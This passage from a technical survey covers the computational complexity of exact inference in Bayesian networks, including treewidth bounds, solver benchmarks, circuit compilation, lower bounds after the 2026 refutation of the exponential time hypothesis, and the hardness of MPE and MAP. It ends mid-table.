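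### Random networks

Sparse networks with no particular structure tend to have large treewidth. Gao (2012), in *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference*, studied random two-layer networks with n nodes on top, such as diseases, and m nodes below, such as symptoms, each with d parents chosen at random from the top layer. When d = 3, as n grows, the treewidth almost certainly stays at 4 or less if m/n is below 1/6, and almost certainly grows in proportion to n if m/n is above about 0.63. Gao did not determine how treewidth behaves between these two ratios.

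The upper threshold comes from a counting argument. A graph of small treewidth always has a small set of nodes whose removal splits the rest into two parts, each with at least a third of the remaining nodes. A split is clean only if no symptom has parents in both parts. When n is large and the removed set is a tiny fraction of it, the three parents of a random symptom all avoid one of the parts with probability at most about (1/3)³ + (2/3)³ = 1/3. A given split is therefore clean for all m symptoms with probability at most about (1/3)ᵐ. There are roughly 2ⁿ ways to split the diseases, so the expected number of clean splits is at most about 2ⁿ/3ᵐ, which tends to zero once m/n exceeds ln 2/ln 3 ≈ 0.63.

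With 600 diseases, the two thresholds are 100 and about 380 symptoms. Gao mentions a medical database, QMR-DT, with about 600 diseases and 4,000 symptoms, well above both thresholds. The theorem does not directly apply to QMR-DT because its links are not random, but Gao reports that exact inference on it is still generally intractable. He also concludes that purely random networks are a poor benchmark for algorithms based on tree decompositions, because such algorithms are bound to fail on them.

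### Real networks and current solvers

Networks that people build are often far from random. Heng, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Decomposition for Bayesian Networks*, applied the minimum-degree and minimum-fill rules to six standard networks with 20 to 441 variables:

| Network | Width found |
|---|---|
| Child | 3 |
| Alarm | 4 |
| Hailfinder | 4 |
| Hepar2 | 6 |
| Win95pts | 8 |
| Pigs | 10 (minimum fill), 11 (minimum degree) |

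Pigs is the largest of the six, with 441 variables. Each variable has three values, so at width 10 the largest table has 3¹¹ = 177,147 entries, which a laptop handles easily.

The number of variables alone is a poor guide to the difficulty of inference. Chavira and Darwiche (2008), in *On probabilistic inference by weighted model counting*, report junction-tree times for several versions of the medical network Munin. Munin1 has 189 variables and a largest table of about 2²⁷ entries, and computing all its posteriors for one set of evidence took 82.6 seconds. Munin4 has 1,041 variables, but its largest table has only about 2²¹ entries, and the same task took 8.6 seconds. The review *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) advises users to check the treewidth before turning to approximate methods.

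Better software has made exact inference much faster at a given width. Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Parallel Exact Inference on Bayesian Networks*, ran 2,000 test cases on each of six networks, with a fifth of the variables observed. On Munin4, an older library, UnBBayes, took 258,194 seconds, almost three days. Their parallel junction-tree program took 3,021 seconds on a machine with 52 processor cores, or about 1.5 seconds per case. Roa-Villescas, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in the Era of Tensor Networks and Differential Programming*, treat the tables as multidimensional arrays and order the multiplications using methods from quantum circuit simulation. They report speedups of three to four orders of magnitude over several established solvers.

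These gains are modest compared with the exponential growth in running time. An 85-fold speedup, like the one on Munin4, allows about six more two-valued variables in the largest table for the same running time, and a 10,000-fold speedup allows about thirteen. Memory is often the tighter limit. *Node Splitting* (2012) describes grids with treewidths in the low thirties as just out of reach for traditional exact algorithms. At width 32, a single table of 2³³ entries takes about 69 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry.

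The difficulty of inference also depends on the query, because leaving out parts of the network that are irrelevant to it may lower the width. Heng and colleagues tested a method that prunes these parts on the graph of Pathfinder, a network of 109 variables, using two-valued variables and random probability tables. Their method was about thirteen times faster than a conventional junction tree for joint queries about two variables, but hardly faster for queries about 25. Any algorithm that computes the joint table for 25 two-valued variables has to produce more than 33 million entries.

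### Fast inference at large width

Treewidth depends only on the graph, not on the numbers in the tables. Chavira and Darwiche point out that the standard algorithms take time proportional to n · 2ʷ in the best case as well as the worst, because they fill in every table entry even if most are zero. In the 3-SAT network, for example, only 16 of the 512 complete assignments have nonzero probability.

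Several patterns in the tables allow shortcuts:

- **Determinism.** Some entries are 0 or 1, so many products vanish.
- **Context-specific independence.** A parent matters only when another variable has a certain value. A child's gene may be a copy of one of two parental genes, depending on a third variable, the selector. Once the selector is known, one of the two parental genes is irrelevant.
- **Symmetry.** The probability depends only on how many parents are true, and not on which ones.

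If the centre of the star with 30 parents has a symmetric table, one that depends only on how many parents are true, it needs 31 probabilities instead of a billion rows. If the parents are independent, a program can go through them one by one and update the distribution of the number that are true, computing fewer than 500 numbers in all. Rosenkrantz and colleagues prove that inference takes polynomial time whenever the tables are symmetric and the original graph, before moralising, has bounded treewidth. Both conditions are needed, because inference is #P-hard for symmetric tables on graphs of unbounded treewidth, and also for other concisely described tables on directed trees.

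Determinism can help even when the exact function is unknown. Suppose X is a function of Y, and two other tables link X to Z and to W. Eliminating X the ordinary way builds a table over all four variables. *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* (2022) shows that the table for X given Y can be used twice, once with each of the other two tables. For any value of Y, only one value of X has a nonzero entry, so both copies pick out the same value of X and the result is unchanged. No table then needs more than three variables. The width after such simplifications is called causal treewidth, and *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) uses it alongside ordinary treewidth to measure the complexity of counterfactual queries.

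A more general technique is to compile the network into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. For season and flu alone, the circuit computes

0.5 · s · (0.2 · f + 0.8 · f′) + 0.5 · s′ · (0.05 · f + 0.95 · f′)

where s is 1 if the evidence allows winter and 0 if it rules winter out. The other three inputs do the same for the rest of the year (s′), flu (f) and no flu (f′). If the patient has flu, f′ is 0 and the others are 1, and the value is 0.125, the probability of flu. The derivative with respect to s is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the probability of winter and flu together, so the posterior probability of winter is 0.1/0.125 = 0.8. One pass through the circuit gives the value and a second gives all the derivatives, and with them all the posteriors. Chavira, Allen and Darwiche (2012), in *Exploiting Evidence in Probabilistic Inference*, note that every junction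 tree contains a circuit of this kind, and that its two passes of messages correspond to these two steps.

A compiler can often find a much smaller circuit by leaving out products that contain a zero and sharing parts that recur. Chavira and Darwiche do this by encoding the network as a logical formula with weights, so that inference becomes a weighted version of counting solutions. They measured the time to compute all posteriors for one set of evidence, averaged over sixteen sets:

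| Network | Variables | Largest junction-tree table | Junction tree | Circuit | Compilation, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 109 | 2¹⁵ entries | 0.105 s | 0.004 s | 20 s |
| Water | 32 | 2²⁰ | 1.418 s | 0.013 s | 5 s |
| Mildew | 35 | 2²¹ | 0.837 s | 0.209 s | 7,484 s |
| Munin1 | 189 | 2²⁷ | 82.6 s | 2.8 s | 1,535 s |

Compilation pays for itself after four queries on Water but only after about 12,000 on Mildew.

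Circuits can handle networks with many zero probabilities even when the width makes a junction tree infeasible. For one such network, the largest junction-tree table would have had 2²³³ entries. Chavira and Darwiche compiled this network into a circuit in 33 minutes, and evaluating the circuit then took 13 seconds per set of evidence.

Fixing the evidence before compiling can reduce the work further. Chavira and colleagues tried this on networks for genetic linkage analysis, which locates genes on a chromosome from family data. They could not compile any of these networks without evidence. For one network, whose largest table had about 2¹⁰⁷ entries, compiling with the evidence took 29 minutes. Adding facts about the family's genes that follow logically from the evidence cut the largest table to 2¹⁶ entries and the compilation time to nine seconds.

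When there is no structure to exploit, searching for it is wasted effort. In that case, Chavira and Darwiche say, variable elimination beats the version of their method that searches for solutions without compiling, by a constant factor that may be very large. Most of these methods also need the structure to be visible in the tables as written. To get around this, Hamid and Braun propose rewriting a network so that the amount of computation depends mainly on a single large table, then splitting that table into a sum of tables that have useful structure.

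## Whether small treewidth is necessary

Small treewidth makes exact inference fast, but some other property of the graph might do so too. Planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, often have large treewidth, as grids do. If planarity were enough for fast inference, network designers would have another option. Zeros and symmetries in the probability tables can make inference easy at any treewidth, but the question here concerns the graph alone. A graph property guarantees fast inference only if some algorithm is fast for every choice of tables on graphs with that property.

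Nodes with many parents raise the treewidth, but they need not make inference slow relative to the size of the tables, as in the star with 30 parents. The interesting cases are therefore networks with small tables.

### A reduction that preserves treewidth

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, argued that small treewidth is necessary for any algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks. They started from constraint satisfaction, the problem of giving each variable a value so that every constraint holds. Each constraint lists the allowed pairs of values for two variables, and the problem's graph joins every two variables that share a constraint. Their example has four variables with values a, b and c:

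| Variables | Allowed pairs of values |
|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | aa, ba |
| X₁, X₄ | aa, ab, ba, ca |
| X₂, X₃ | ab, ba, bc, cb |
| X₃, X₄ | ba, bb |

X₂ must be a, so X₃ must be b. The pair (X₁, X₄) can then be (a, a), (a, b) or (b, a), so three of the 81 assignments are solutions. The graph is a four-node cycle, which has treewidth 2.

The corresponding network is like the earlier one for 3-SAT, but it has a node with equally likely values for each variable instead of the coins, and a node for each constraint instead of the clauses. In the example, the last "and" node is true with probability 3/81. In general, this probability is above zero exactly when a solution exists.

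The difficulty is combining the constraints without raising the treewidth much. A single "and" node with all the constraint nodes as parents would turn them into one large clique, and Kwisthout and colleagues warn that even a balanced binary tree of "and" nodes would raise the treewidth too much. They instead arrange the "and" nodes along a tree decomposition. Each bag gets one "and" node, whose parents are the constraint nodes in that bag and the "and" nodes of the bags directly below. If each bag has at most two bags directly below it, it gains at most three nodes, so the treewidth rises by at most three.

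This reduction transfers a theorem of Marx from constraint satisfaction to inference. In 2007 Marx considered any class of graphs with unbounded treewidth whose members a program can list. He proved that ETH fails if some algorithm solves all constraint problems on these graphs in time

f(G) · ‖I‖^o(tw/log tw)

where ‖I‖ is the size of the problem, G is its graph and tw is the treewidth of G. The function f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. The "o" means that the exponent becomes negligible compared with tw/log tw as the treewidth grows. Elimination on variables with d values builds tables of up to d^(tw+1) entries, an exponent of about tw. Under ETH, then, no algorithm could improve on that exponent by much more than a logarithmic factor. Through the reduction, Kwisthout and colleagues obtained the same bound for deciding whether a probability is above zero, even without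 evidence.

The reduction needs a good tree decomposition, and finding the best one is NP-hard. The theorem still holds because f(G) can include the time spent on the search.

Marx's theorem covers every listable class of graphs with unbounded treewidth, but the version for networks covers only algorithms that accept arbitrary networks. Kwisthout and colleagues acknowledge that planarity or a particular arrangement of arrows might still allow a faster method. The theorem also requires variables with unboundedly many values. If every variable has two values, listing all 2ⁿ assignments takes time that depends only on the graph, apart from a polynomial factor. The factor f(G) in the bound already allows for this time, so the bound rules out no algorithms for two-valued variables.

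### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

In October 2026 internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that refute ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model produced the core of its algorithm on October 16, with 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's bound of 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, times a polynomial, holds for 3-SAT and, for every fixed k, for counting the solutions of k-SAT formulas, in which each clause has at most k terms. Both companies also produced proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. According to Computational Complexity, O'Donnell and Kintali soon posted simpler proofs. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports another, 18 pages long, by Mazor and Pass.

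*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. The formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)" has five solutions, but one cannot count the solutions of each clause separately because both clauses contain x₂. The method writes each clause as a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 otherwise. In the second clause, it replaces x₂ with (1 − T)·x₂ + T·x₃, where T is an adjustable number. Multiplying the two polynomials and summing over all eight assignments gives 5 − 2T.

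At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the formula splits into two independent parts, one with three solutions and the other with one, and their product is 3. This value and the slope at T = 1, which is −2, determine the line, and its value at T = 0 is the count, 5. Larger formulas give curves of higher degree. The method reconstructs the curve from its values and derivatives at several points where the formula almost splits into small groups. OpenAI's other method, which combines small tables along a network, gives the stronger bound stated above.

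These algorithms make no difference to practical inference. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm with the stronger bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Dias and Lima traced the constants in the proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable and found that the guaranteed running time stays above 2ⁿ until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

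The 2010 theorem shows that if such an inference algorithm exists, then ETH fails. That implication is still correct, but since ETH has been refuted, the theorem is no longer a reason to think that no such algorithm exists. The 2010 conclusion may still be true, and other assumptions support much of it.

### Replacing the assumption

FPT ≠ W[1] is enough to rule out inference in time f(G) · ‖B‖^c for any fixed c, where ‖B‖ is the size of the network and G is now its moral graph. Clique can be written as a constraint problem with k variables, whose possible values are the nodes of the given graph, where every two variables must take adjacent nodes as values. Since every two variables share a constraint, the treewidth is k − 1, and the 2010 reduction produces a network of treewidth at most k + 2. An inference algorithm with a fixed exponent would therefore make Clique fixed-parameter tractable.

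Grohe proved a more general theorem for constraint satisfaction in 2007. If FPT ≠ W[1], no listable class of graphs with unbounded treewidth allows a polynomial-time algorithm for all constraint problems on it. Through the reduction, the result also applies to the networks built from the graphs in such a class. The exponent in the running time must grow without limit as the treewidth grows, but the assumption doesn't rule out growth as slow as log log tw.

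In *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022) directly proved the related result that deciding whether a probability is above zero is W[1]-complete when the parameter is the number of variables. Their network for Clique has k variables for the chosen nodes, one for each pair of them and a final "and" node. For a clique of ten nodes in a graph of 1,000, the network needs only 10 + 45 + 1 = 56 variables, but ten of them have 1,000 values each.

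So no number computed from the graph alone can make inference fixed-parameter tractable when variables can have any number of values, unless FPT = W[1]. There are only finitely many graphs on n nodes, so any such number is bounded by some function of n, and an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable in that number would also be fixed-parameter tractable in n. This applies to treewidth too, since elimination is fixed-parameter tractable in treewidth only when the number of values is fixed.

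A stronger assumption again gives a specific lower bound on inference time. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a hypothesis that Szeider proposed after the refutation. The task is to find a clique with one node from each row in a graph whose nodes form k rows of k. Trying every choice takes 2^O(k log k) steps, and the hypothesis is that no deterministic algorithm takes only 2^o(k log k). No known way of using the new SAT algorithms achieves this on all such graphs. Szeider showed that the hypothesis rules out F(k) · n^o(k) time for Clique, for every computable function F. Combined with the 2010 reduction, the hypothesis therefore also rules out inference in time f(G) · ‖B‖^o(tw). This last result is a derivation, not a published theorem. It is slightly stronger than the 2010 bound because it has no logarithm, but it too applies only to algorithms that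 accept arbitrary networks.

### Two-valued variables

In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008) studied how hard inference over two-valued variables is on the easiest graph of each treewidth k. One may pick any graph of treewidth k and design an algorithm just for it, but the running time is measured on the worst tables for that graph. They concluded that even on the easiest graphs, inference takes more than polynomial time in k.

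The argument uses graph minors. A minor of a graph is any graph obtained from it by deleting nodes or edges, or by merging the two ends of an edge. Tables can imitate these operations. A table filled with ones effectively deletes an edge, and a table that forces two variables to be equal effectively merges them. An algorithm that solves inference problems on a graph can therefore also solve them on the graph's minors.

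Inference is NP-hard on planar graphs. Every planar graph is a minor of some grid that is not much larger, and that grid is a minor of every graph with large enough treewidth. Fast inference on any sequence of graphs with growing treewidth would therefore give fast inference on all planar graphs, as long as the treewidth needed to guarantee a g × g grid minor is not too large. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote, the best proven bound on that treewidth was 2^O(g⁵), which is far too large for this argument. They assumed that a polynomial in g was enough and called this the grid-minor hypothesis, which Chekuri and Chuzhoy have since proved.

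The remaining assumption is NP ⊄ P/poly. P/poly contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time given a short piece of advice that depends only on the length of the input. The proof needs such advice because finding the grid inside a given graph may be hard. The assumption implies P ≠ NP and is widely believed, and the refutation of ETH does not contradict it.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied undirected models in which each edge has a table giving a non-negative weight to each pair of values its two variables can take. A Bayesian network can represent such a model by giving the two variables on each edge a common child and observing that child to be true. The probability that the child is true, given its parents' values, is the weight for those values divided by the largest weight in the table. Each of these children has only two neighbours in the moral graph, so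 adding them cannot raise a treewidth of 2 or more. The hardness result therefore applies to Bayesian networks in which no node has more than two parents.

A class of graphs can have unbounded treewidth and still allow polynomial-time inference, if the treewidth grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, n. With two-valued variables, elimination at width w uses about n · 2^(w+1) table entries, which is 2n² when w = log₂ n. For 1,000 variables and width 10, it uses about two million. The theorem rules out polynomial time only when the treewidth is at least some fixed power of n, such as √n, and leaves open the range between logarithmic growth and such powers.

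Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave a sharper version for part of this range, assuming ETH. For planar graphs, it gave a running time of at least 2^Ω(√k), meaning an exponent of at least a constant times √k. ETH can no longer support this bound, but an older assumption gives almost the same one. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt formulated in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm solves satisfiability for lists of clauses of total length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms improve the exponent by less than any fixed power, so they do not contradict SH. The paper shows that many bounds derived from ETH also follow from SH with slightly smaller exponents. In the planar case, the exponent √k becomes k^(1/2−ε), provided that SH also holds for algorithms that receive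 advice.

For algorithms that accept arbitrary networks, FPT ≠ W[1] gives a stronger bound. Molter derives from earlier work that, under this assumption, no algorithm can decide in time 2^(t/log t), times a polynomial, whether a graph of treewidth t can be coloured with four colours so that neighbours differ. The same holds for any exponent that eventually falls below every fixed fraction of t, if one can compute when it does. Four-colouring is a constraint problem in which two fair coins can represent each node's colour, so the 2010 reduction turns it into a network of two-valued variables with about twice the treewidth. The reduction requires a good tree decomposition, which the construction of the hard graphs supplies.

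Therefore, no algorithm can perform inference on all networks of two-valued variables in time 2^(tw/log tw) times a polynomial unless FPT = W[1]. This is also a derivation, not a published theorem, but if it is right, a general-purpose algorithm essentially cannot avoid elimination's exponential dependence on treewidth.

### What the counting algorithm means for sparse networks

The algorithm that refuted ETH also gives a new upper bound for some networks. The argument is again a derivation that encodes table entries as coin tosses. Suppose a network has N two-valued nodes, each with at most p parents, and every table entry is a multiple of 2⁻ᵇ. If each node has b fair coins, its value is a fixed function of its parents and its coins. One can write these functions as a k-SAT formula with k = p + b + 1 and N(b + 1) variables. Each outcome of the coins corresponds to exactly one solution.

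For the network of season and flu with three coins per node, the formula has eight variables and clauses of at most five terms. Its solutions correspond to the 64 coin outcomes counted earlier, and adding a clause that requires flu leaves the same 12 as before.

If p and b are fixed while N grows, the number of clauses per variable stays bounded. For such formulas OpenAI has a better bound of 2^O(n/√(log n)), times a polynomial. A posterior needs two counts and a division, so exact inference on these networks takes at most

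2^O(N/√(log N))

steps, times a polynomial, whatever the treewidth. Under ETH this would have been impossible, because the 3-SAT networks described earlier have few parents and table entries of 0, 1/2 and 1.

The new bound improves on elimination only when the treewidth is nearly proportional to N, as it is in Gao's random networks with many symptoms. A square grid of N variables has treewidth √N, so elimination is much faster there. The new bound is also consistent with the one derived from four-colouring, because the hard networks in that argument have a treewidth of roughly the logarithm of their size, which is far smaller than N/√(log N).

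Longer table entries reduce the gain. Comparing the coins with a table entry digit by digit keeps the clauses short, but the number of variables still grows in proportion to N · b. When b reaches about log N, there are N log N variables and the bound is no better than checking all 2^N assignments. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for graph problems whose solutions must be connected. The natural encoding of connectedness needs about n log n variables, too many for the new algorithms to help.

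If SH holds, the bound for sparse networks is close to the best possible. The number of nodes in a 3-SAT network is proportional to the total number of variables and clauses in the formula, so an inference algorithm that took 2^(N^0.99) steps on such networks would contradict SH.

### Memory

Elimination also uses a great deal of memory, and Bodlaender and colleagues give reasons to think this is unavoidable. They consider a program that samples a network from parents to children and discards a value once all the variable's children have been sampled. Their parameter is the largest number of earlier values the program has to store at any point, under the best sampling order. It is one for a chain and two for the congestion network, since the program can discard the season after it has sampled flu and allergy. The parameter is never smaller than the treewidth of the moral graph.

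With this parameter, k, deciding whether a probability is above zero is complete for the class XNLP. This class contains the problems that a machine able to guess correctly can solve in time f(k) times a polynomial, using memory of only f(k) times the logarithm of the input size. For this problem, the machine guesses the variables' values one at a time, checks that each value has a probability above zero, and discards it when it is no longer needed.

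Ordinary computers cannot guess in this way. Pilipczuk and Wrochna conjectured that no deterministic algorithm for an XNLP-hard problem combines running time ‖B‖^g(k) with memory f(k) · ‖B‖^c, for computable functions f and g and a constant c. If the conjecture is true, no deterministic inference algorithm achieves both bounds. A junction tree achieves the running time, but its tables may need memory of order ‖B‖^k. Listing the assignments one at a time needs very little memory but takes time exponential in the number of variables.

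The threshold question is complete for a corresponding class based on majorities. That result requires table entries to be fractions written in unary, where the number 20 takes twenty symbols. Bodlaender and colleagues concede that this may look artificial.

The conjecture also has consequences for two-valued variables, though this last step is a derivation. About log₂ d two-valued variables can represent one variable with d values, so the hard networks can be converted to two-valued networks whose treewidth is larger by a logarithmic factor. If the conjecture holds, no algorithm can solve these networks in 2^O(tw) time and 2^(tw/log tw) memory, even if both bounds are multiplied by a polynomial. Matching the speed of a junction tree would therefore take memory nearly exponential in the treewidth.

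## The most probable explanation and MAP

A posterior gives the probability of one value of one variable, but a physician may want an account of the whole case. The most probable explanation (MPE) is the likeliest joint assignment to all the unobserved variables, given the evidence. MAP, short for "maximum a posteriori", covers only a chosen set of them, the MAP variables. It is the likeliest joint assignment to that set after summing out the other unobserved variables. If e is the evidence, m an assignment to the MAP variables and u an assignment to the other unobserved variables, then

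MPE: the m and u that maximise P(m, u, e)

MAP: the m that maximises Σᵤ P(m, u, e)

Dividing by P(e) turns these numbers into posteriors but does not change which assignment wins.

MPE and MAP can disagree. Suppose that, given the evidence, hypothesis h₁ has probability 0.6 and hypothesis h₂ has 0.4. The network divides h₁ into three sub-cases with probability 0.2 each, while h₂ has only one. The most probable complete assignment is h₂ with its single sub-case, so the MPE contains h₂. MAP over the hypothesis alone sums the sub-cases and gives h₁. If the modeller had not divided h₁, the MPE would contain h₁ too.

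For the congested patient, the largest of the eight products was 0.1330. The MPE is therefore "not winter, no flu, allergy", with posterior 0.1330/0.3285 = 0.405, so it is still more likely to be wrong than right. The second most probable explanation, "winter, flu, no allergy", has posterior 0.219 and reverses all three values. MAP over flu alone is "no flu", with probability 0.686, which agrees with the MPE in this case.

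Picking the most likely value of each variable separately can produce a combination that the evidence rules out. Suppose a machine has stopped because exactly one of its three components has failed, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each component is more likely healthy than not, so picking separately gives three healthy components, which is impossible. MAP over the three components gives the combination in which only the first has failed. Park and Darwiche warn that neither picking values separately nor taking the health variables' values from the MPE usually gives the most likely configuration.

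### The cost of an MPE

The decision version of the MPE problem is to decide whether some complete assignment that agrees with the evidence has a joint probability above a given number q. It is in NP because anyone can check a proposed assignment by multiplying one entry from each table. The earlier 3-SAT network shows that it is also NP-hard. If the evidence is that the output Y is true, a complete assignment has probability 1/16 when its coins satisfy the formula and its other nodes have the values those coins determine, and 0 otherwise. Finding an assignment with probability above zero therefore means finding coin values that satisfy the formula.

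Shimony proved that finding the MPE is NP-hard in the 1994 paper *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, whose title uses "MAP" for the MPE. According to Kwisthout, Shimony's proof reduces Vertex Cover to this problem and holds even if every variable has two values and no node has more than two parents or two children.

Kwisthout and de Campos's short reduction from the same problem can be read as a diagnosis. Suppose three diseases, a, b and c, each have probability 1/4. One symptom appears if the patient has a or b, another appears if the patient has b or c, and the patient has both symptoms. Disease b alone accounts for them, with probability 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/64. Diseases a and c together also account for them, but with probability 3/64, because each additional disease divides the product by three. The MPE is therefore the smallest set of diseases that accounts for every symptom.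 If the diseases are the nodes of a graph and the symptoms are its edges, this set is a smallest vertex cover.

The difficulty of finding the MPE depends on the probability tables as well as the graph. *The Complexity of MAP Inference in Bayesian Networks Specified Through Logical Languages* (Mauá, de Campos and Cozman, 2015) studies this dependence for MAP. If each symptom required both of its diseases, the observed symptoms would determine which diseases must be present, and every other disease could take its more probable value. Kwisthout and de Campos show that the MPE is easy to find in all such "and" networks when every observed value is "true", whatever the treewidth.

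Some closely related questions are harder:

- **Is some assignment's posterior above q?** This is PP-complete. For the congested patient, four look-ups show that the MPE's joint probability exceeds 0.13, but showing that its posterior exceeds 0.4 also requires P(C=1).
- **Is this assignment the MPE?** A better assignment is a short certificate for "no", but nobody knows of a short certificate for "yes". Kwisthout lists the problem as co-NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as showing that a formula has no solution.
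- **What is the k-th likeliest assignment?** If k can be any number, this is harder than computing a posterior, under standard assumptions. It is feasible when both k and the treewidth are small.

Small treewidth also makes the MPE itself easy to find, because elimination works with maxima in place of sums. For the congested patient, the algorithm first maximises over the season and records which season won:

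| Flu, allergy | Largest product over S | Winning season | After multiplying by P(C=1 given F, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.01 | tie | 0.0095 |
| yes, no | 0.09 | winter | 0.0720 |
| no, yes | 0.19 | not winter | 0.1330 |
| no, no | 0.36 | winter | 0.0360 |

The largest number in the last column is 0.1330, and the recorded season completes the assignment. Maxima commute, so any elimination order is valid, and the amount of computation is exponential only in the width. Shimony and Charniak (1990) had already argued in *A New Algorithm for Finding MAP Assignments to Belief Networks* that their search method for the MPE takes linear time on polytrees.

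Elimination's dependence on treewidth is probably close to the best possible for the MPE too. The MPE's joint probability is positive exactly when the probability of the evidence is positive, so the lower bounds on deciding whether a probability is positive also apply to the MPE.

### Why MAP costs more

Checking a proposed MAP answer requires summing over the remaining unobserved variables, which is itself an inference problem. Park and Darwiche proved that deciding whether some assignment to the MAP variables has a probability above q is NP^PP-complete. The problem is in this class because an algorithm can guess the assignment and use a PP oracle to check whether its probability exceeds q.

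The hardness proof starts from the standard problem for NP^PP, which is deciding whether some assignment to a first group of variables makes a formula true for more than half of the assignments to a second group. Park and Darwiche turn the formula into the network of coins and operator nodes described earlier. The MAP variables are the k coins of the first group, and the evidence is that the top node is true. If, for a given MAP assignment, a fraction f of the assignments to the second group satisfy the formula, the joint probability of that MAP assignment and the evidence is f/2ᵏ. This probability exceeds 1/2^(k+1) exactly when f is more than half. For the formula "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)", with x₁ as the only MAP variable, setting x₁ to true gives f = 3/4 and a probability of 3/8, which exceeds the threshold of 1/4.

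Park and Darwiche show that MAP remains NP^PP-complete even in networks of depth 2 with no evidence, only binary variables, and every conditional probability arbitrarily close to 1/2.

The hardness proofs for MPE and MAP do not use the exponential time hypothesis, so they would still hold if it were refuted. If P ≠ NP, neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Showing that MAP is strictly harder than computing a posterior requires another assumption, that NP^PP is larger than PP, which is also unproved but widely believed.

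### The constrained elimination order

Variable elimination can solve MAP by summing out the ordinary variables and maximising over the MAP variables. But sums and maxima do not commute. Suppose flu is the only MAP variable for the congested patient. Summing over season and allergy first gives 0.103 for flu and 0.2255 for no flu, so the maximum is 0.2255. Maximising over flu first, separately for each season and allergy status, gives

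0.028 + 0.072 + 0.133 + 0.0285 = 0.2615

The term 0.072, for winter without allergy, comes from a row with flu, and the other three come from rows without it. The total therefore mixes the two answers and is not the probability of either. Maximising too early can make the result too large but never too small.

The algorithm must therefore finish summing before it maximises, which can require larger tables. For example, a physician with no observations might ask for the most likely combination of season and congestion. The algorithm must first sum out flu and allergy, each of which has three neighbours in the moral graph. The first step needs a table of sixteen entries, although the treewidth is 2 and an unconstrained order needs only eight. The answer is winter without congestion, with probability 0.3545.

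Some valid orders eliminate a MAP variable before an ordinary one, in parts of the network where the two do not interact. Park and Darwiche prove that such orders never help, because one can always rearrange them to put all the MAP variables last without changing the width.

To measure the effect, they generated 100 random networks of 100 variables each and added MAP variables one at a time. The widths they found ranged from 11 to 18 without the constraint and from 22 to 34 with 25 MAP variables. For two-valued variables, a width of 18 means tables of about 500,000 entries, while a width of 34 means about 34 billion. Problems with very few or very many MAP variables were much easier than those in between.

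Variable elimination for MAP can produce enormous tables even on a polytree. Park and Darwiche use a chain S₀ → S₁ → … → Sₙ in which each node after the first also has a parent of its own, X₁ to Xₙ. If every variable has two values, elimination can compute posteriors and the MPE with tables of eight entries. But if the evidence is the value of Sₙ and the MAP variables are X₁ to Xₙ, summing out S₀ leaves a table over X₁ and S₁, summing out S₁ leaves one over X₁, X₂ and S₂, and so on. The final table covers all the X variables and has more than a billion entries for n = 30.

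### Hard even on trees

Elimination needs the exponential table, and Park and Darwiche show that no other algorithm solves MAP on all polytrees in polynomial time either, unless P = NP. Their proof uses the same chain to solve the NP-hard problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses of a formula as possible.

S₀ picks one of the formula's m clauses at random, and X₁ to Xₙ are fair coins for the formula's variables. Each later node in the chain passes on the number of the chosen clause until some coin satisfies that clause, and passes on 0 from then on. Sₙ = 0 thus means that the coins satisfy the chosen clause, and

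P(x, Sₙ = 0) = (number of clauses that x satisfies) / (m · 2ⁿ)

For the earlier formula with three clauses and four variables, an assignment that satisfies all three clauses has probability 3/48, and one that satisfies only two has probability 2/48. MAP over the coins therefore finds an assignment that satisfies the most clauses. The MPE of the same network is easy to find because it also includes the choice of clause, and any clause together with coin values that satisfy it has probability 1/48.

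In this proof the chain variables need m + 1 values each. *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (de Campos, 2010) removed that requirement with a reduction from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, a coin flip for each number determines whether it joins the first group, and each number s in the group contributes a factor of 2^(−s/3), where 3 is half the total. If t is the product of these factors, the tables and evidence give the group a probability proportional to t(1 − t). This is largest at t = 1/2, which happens only when the group sums to 3. For example, the group {3} gives 0.25, while {2} gives 0.233. Most of these factors are irrational, and much of the proof shows that rounding them to a moderate number of digits never changes the answer.

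De Campos also proved that MAP is hard on trees, in which no node has more than one parent. One case is the naive Bayes network, a common design for classifiers in which a single class variable is the parent of every feature. Finding the likeliest class from the features is easy. Finding the likeliest combination of features, with the class summed out, is NP-hard if the class can have any number of values. Later work narrowed the remaining cases:

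| Graph | Values per variable | Treewidth | Complexity of MAP |
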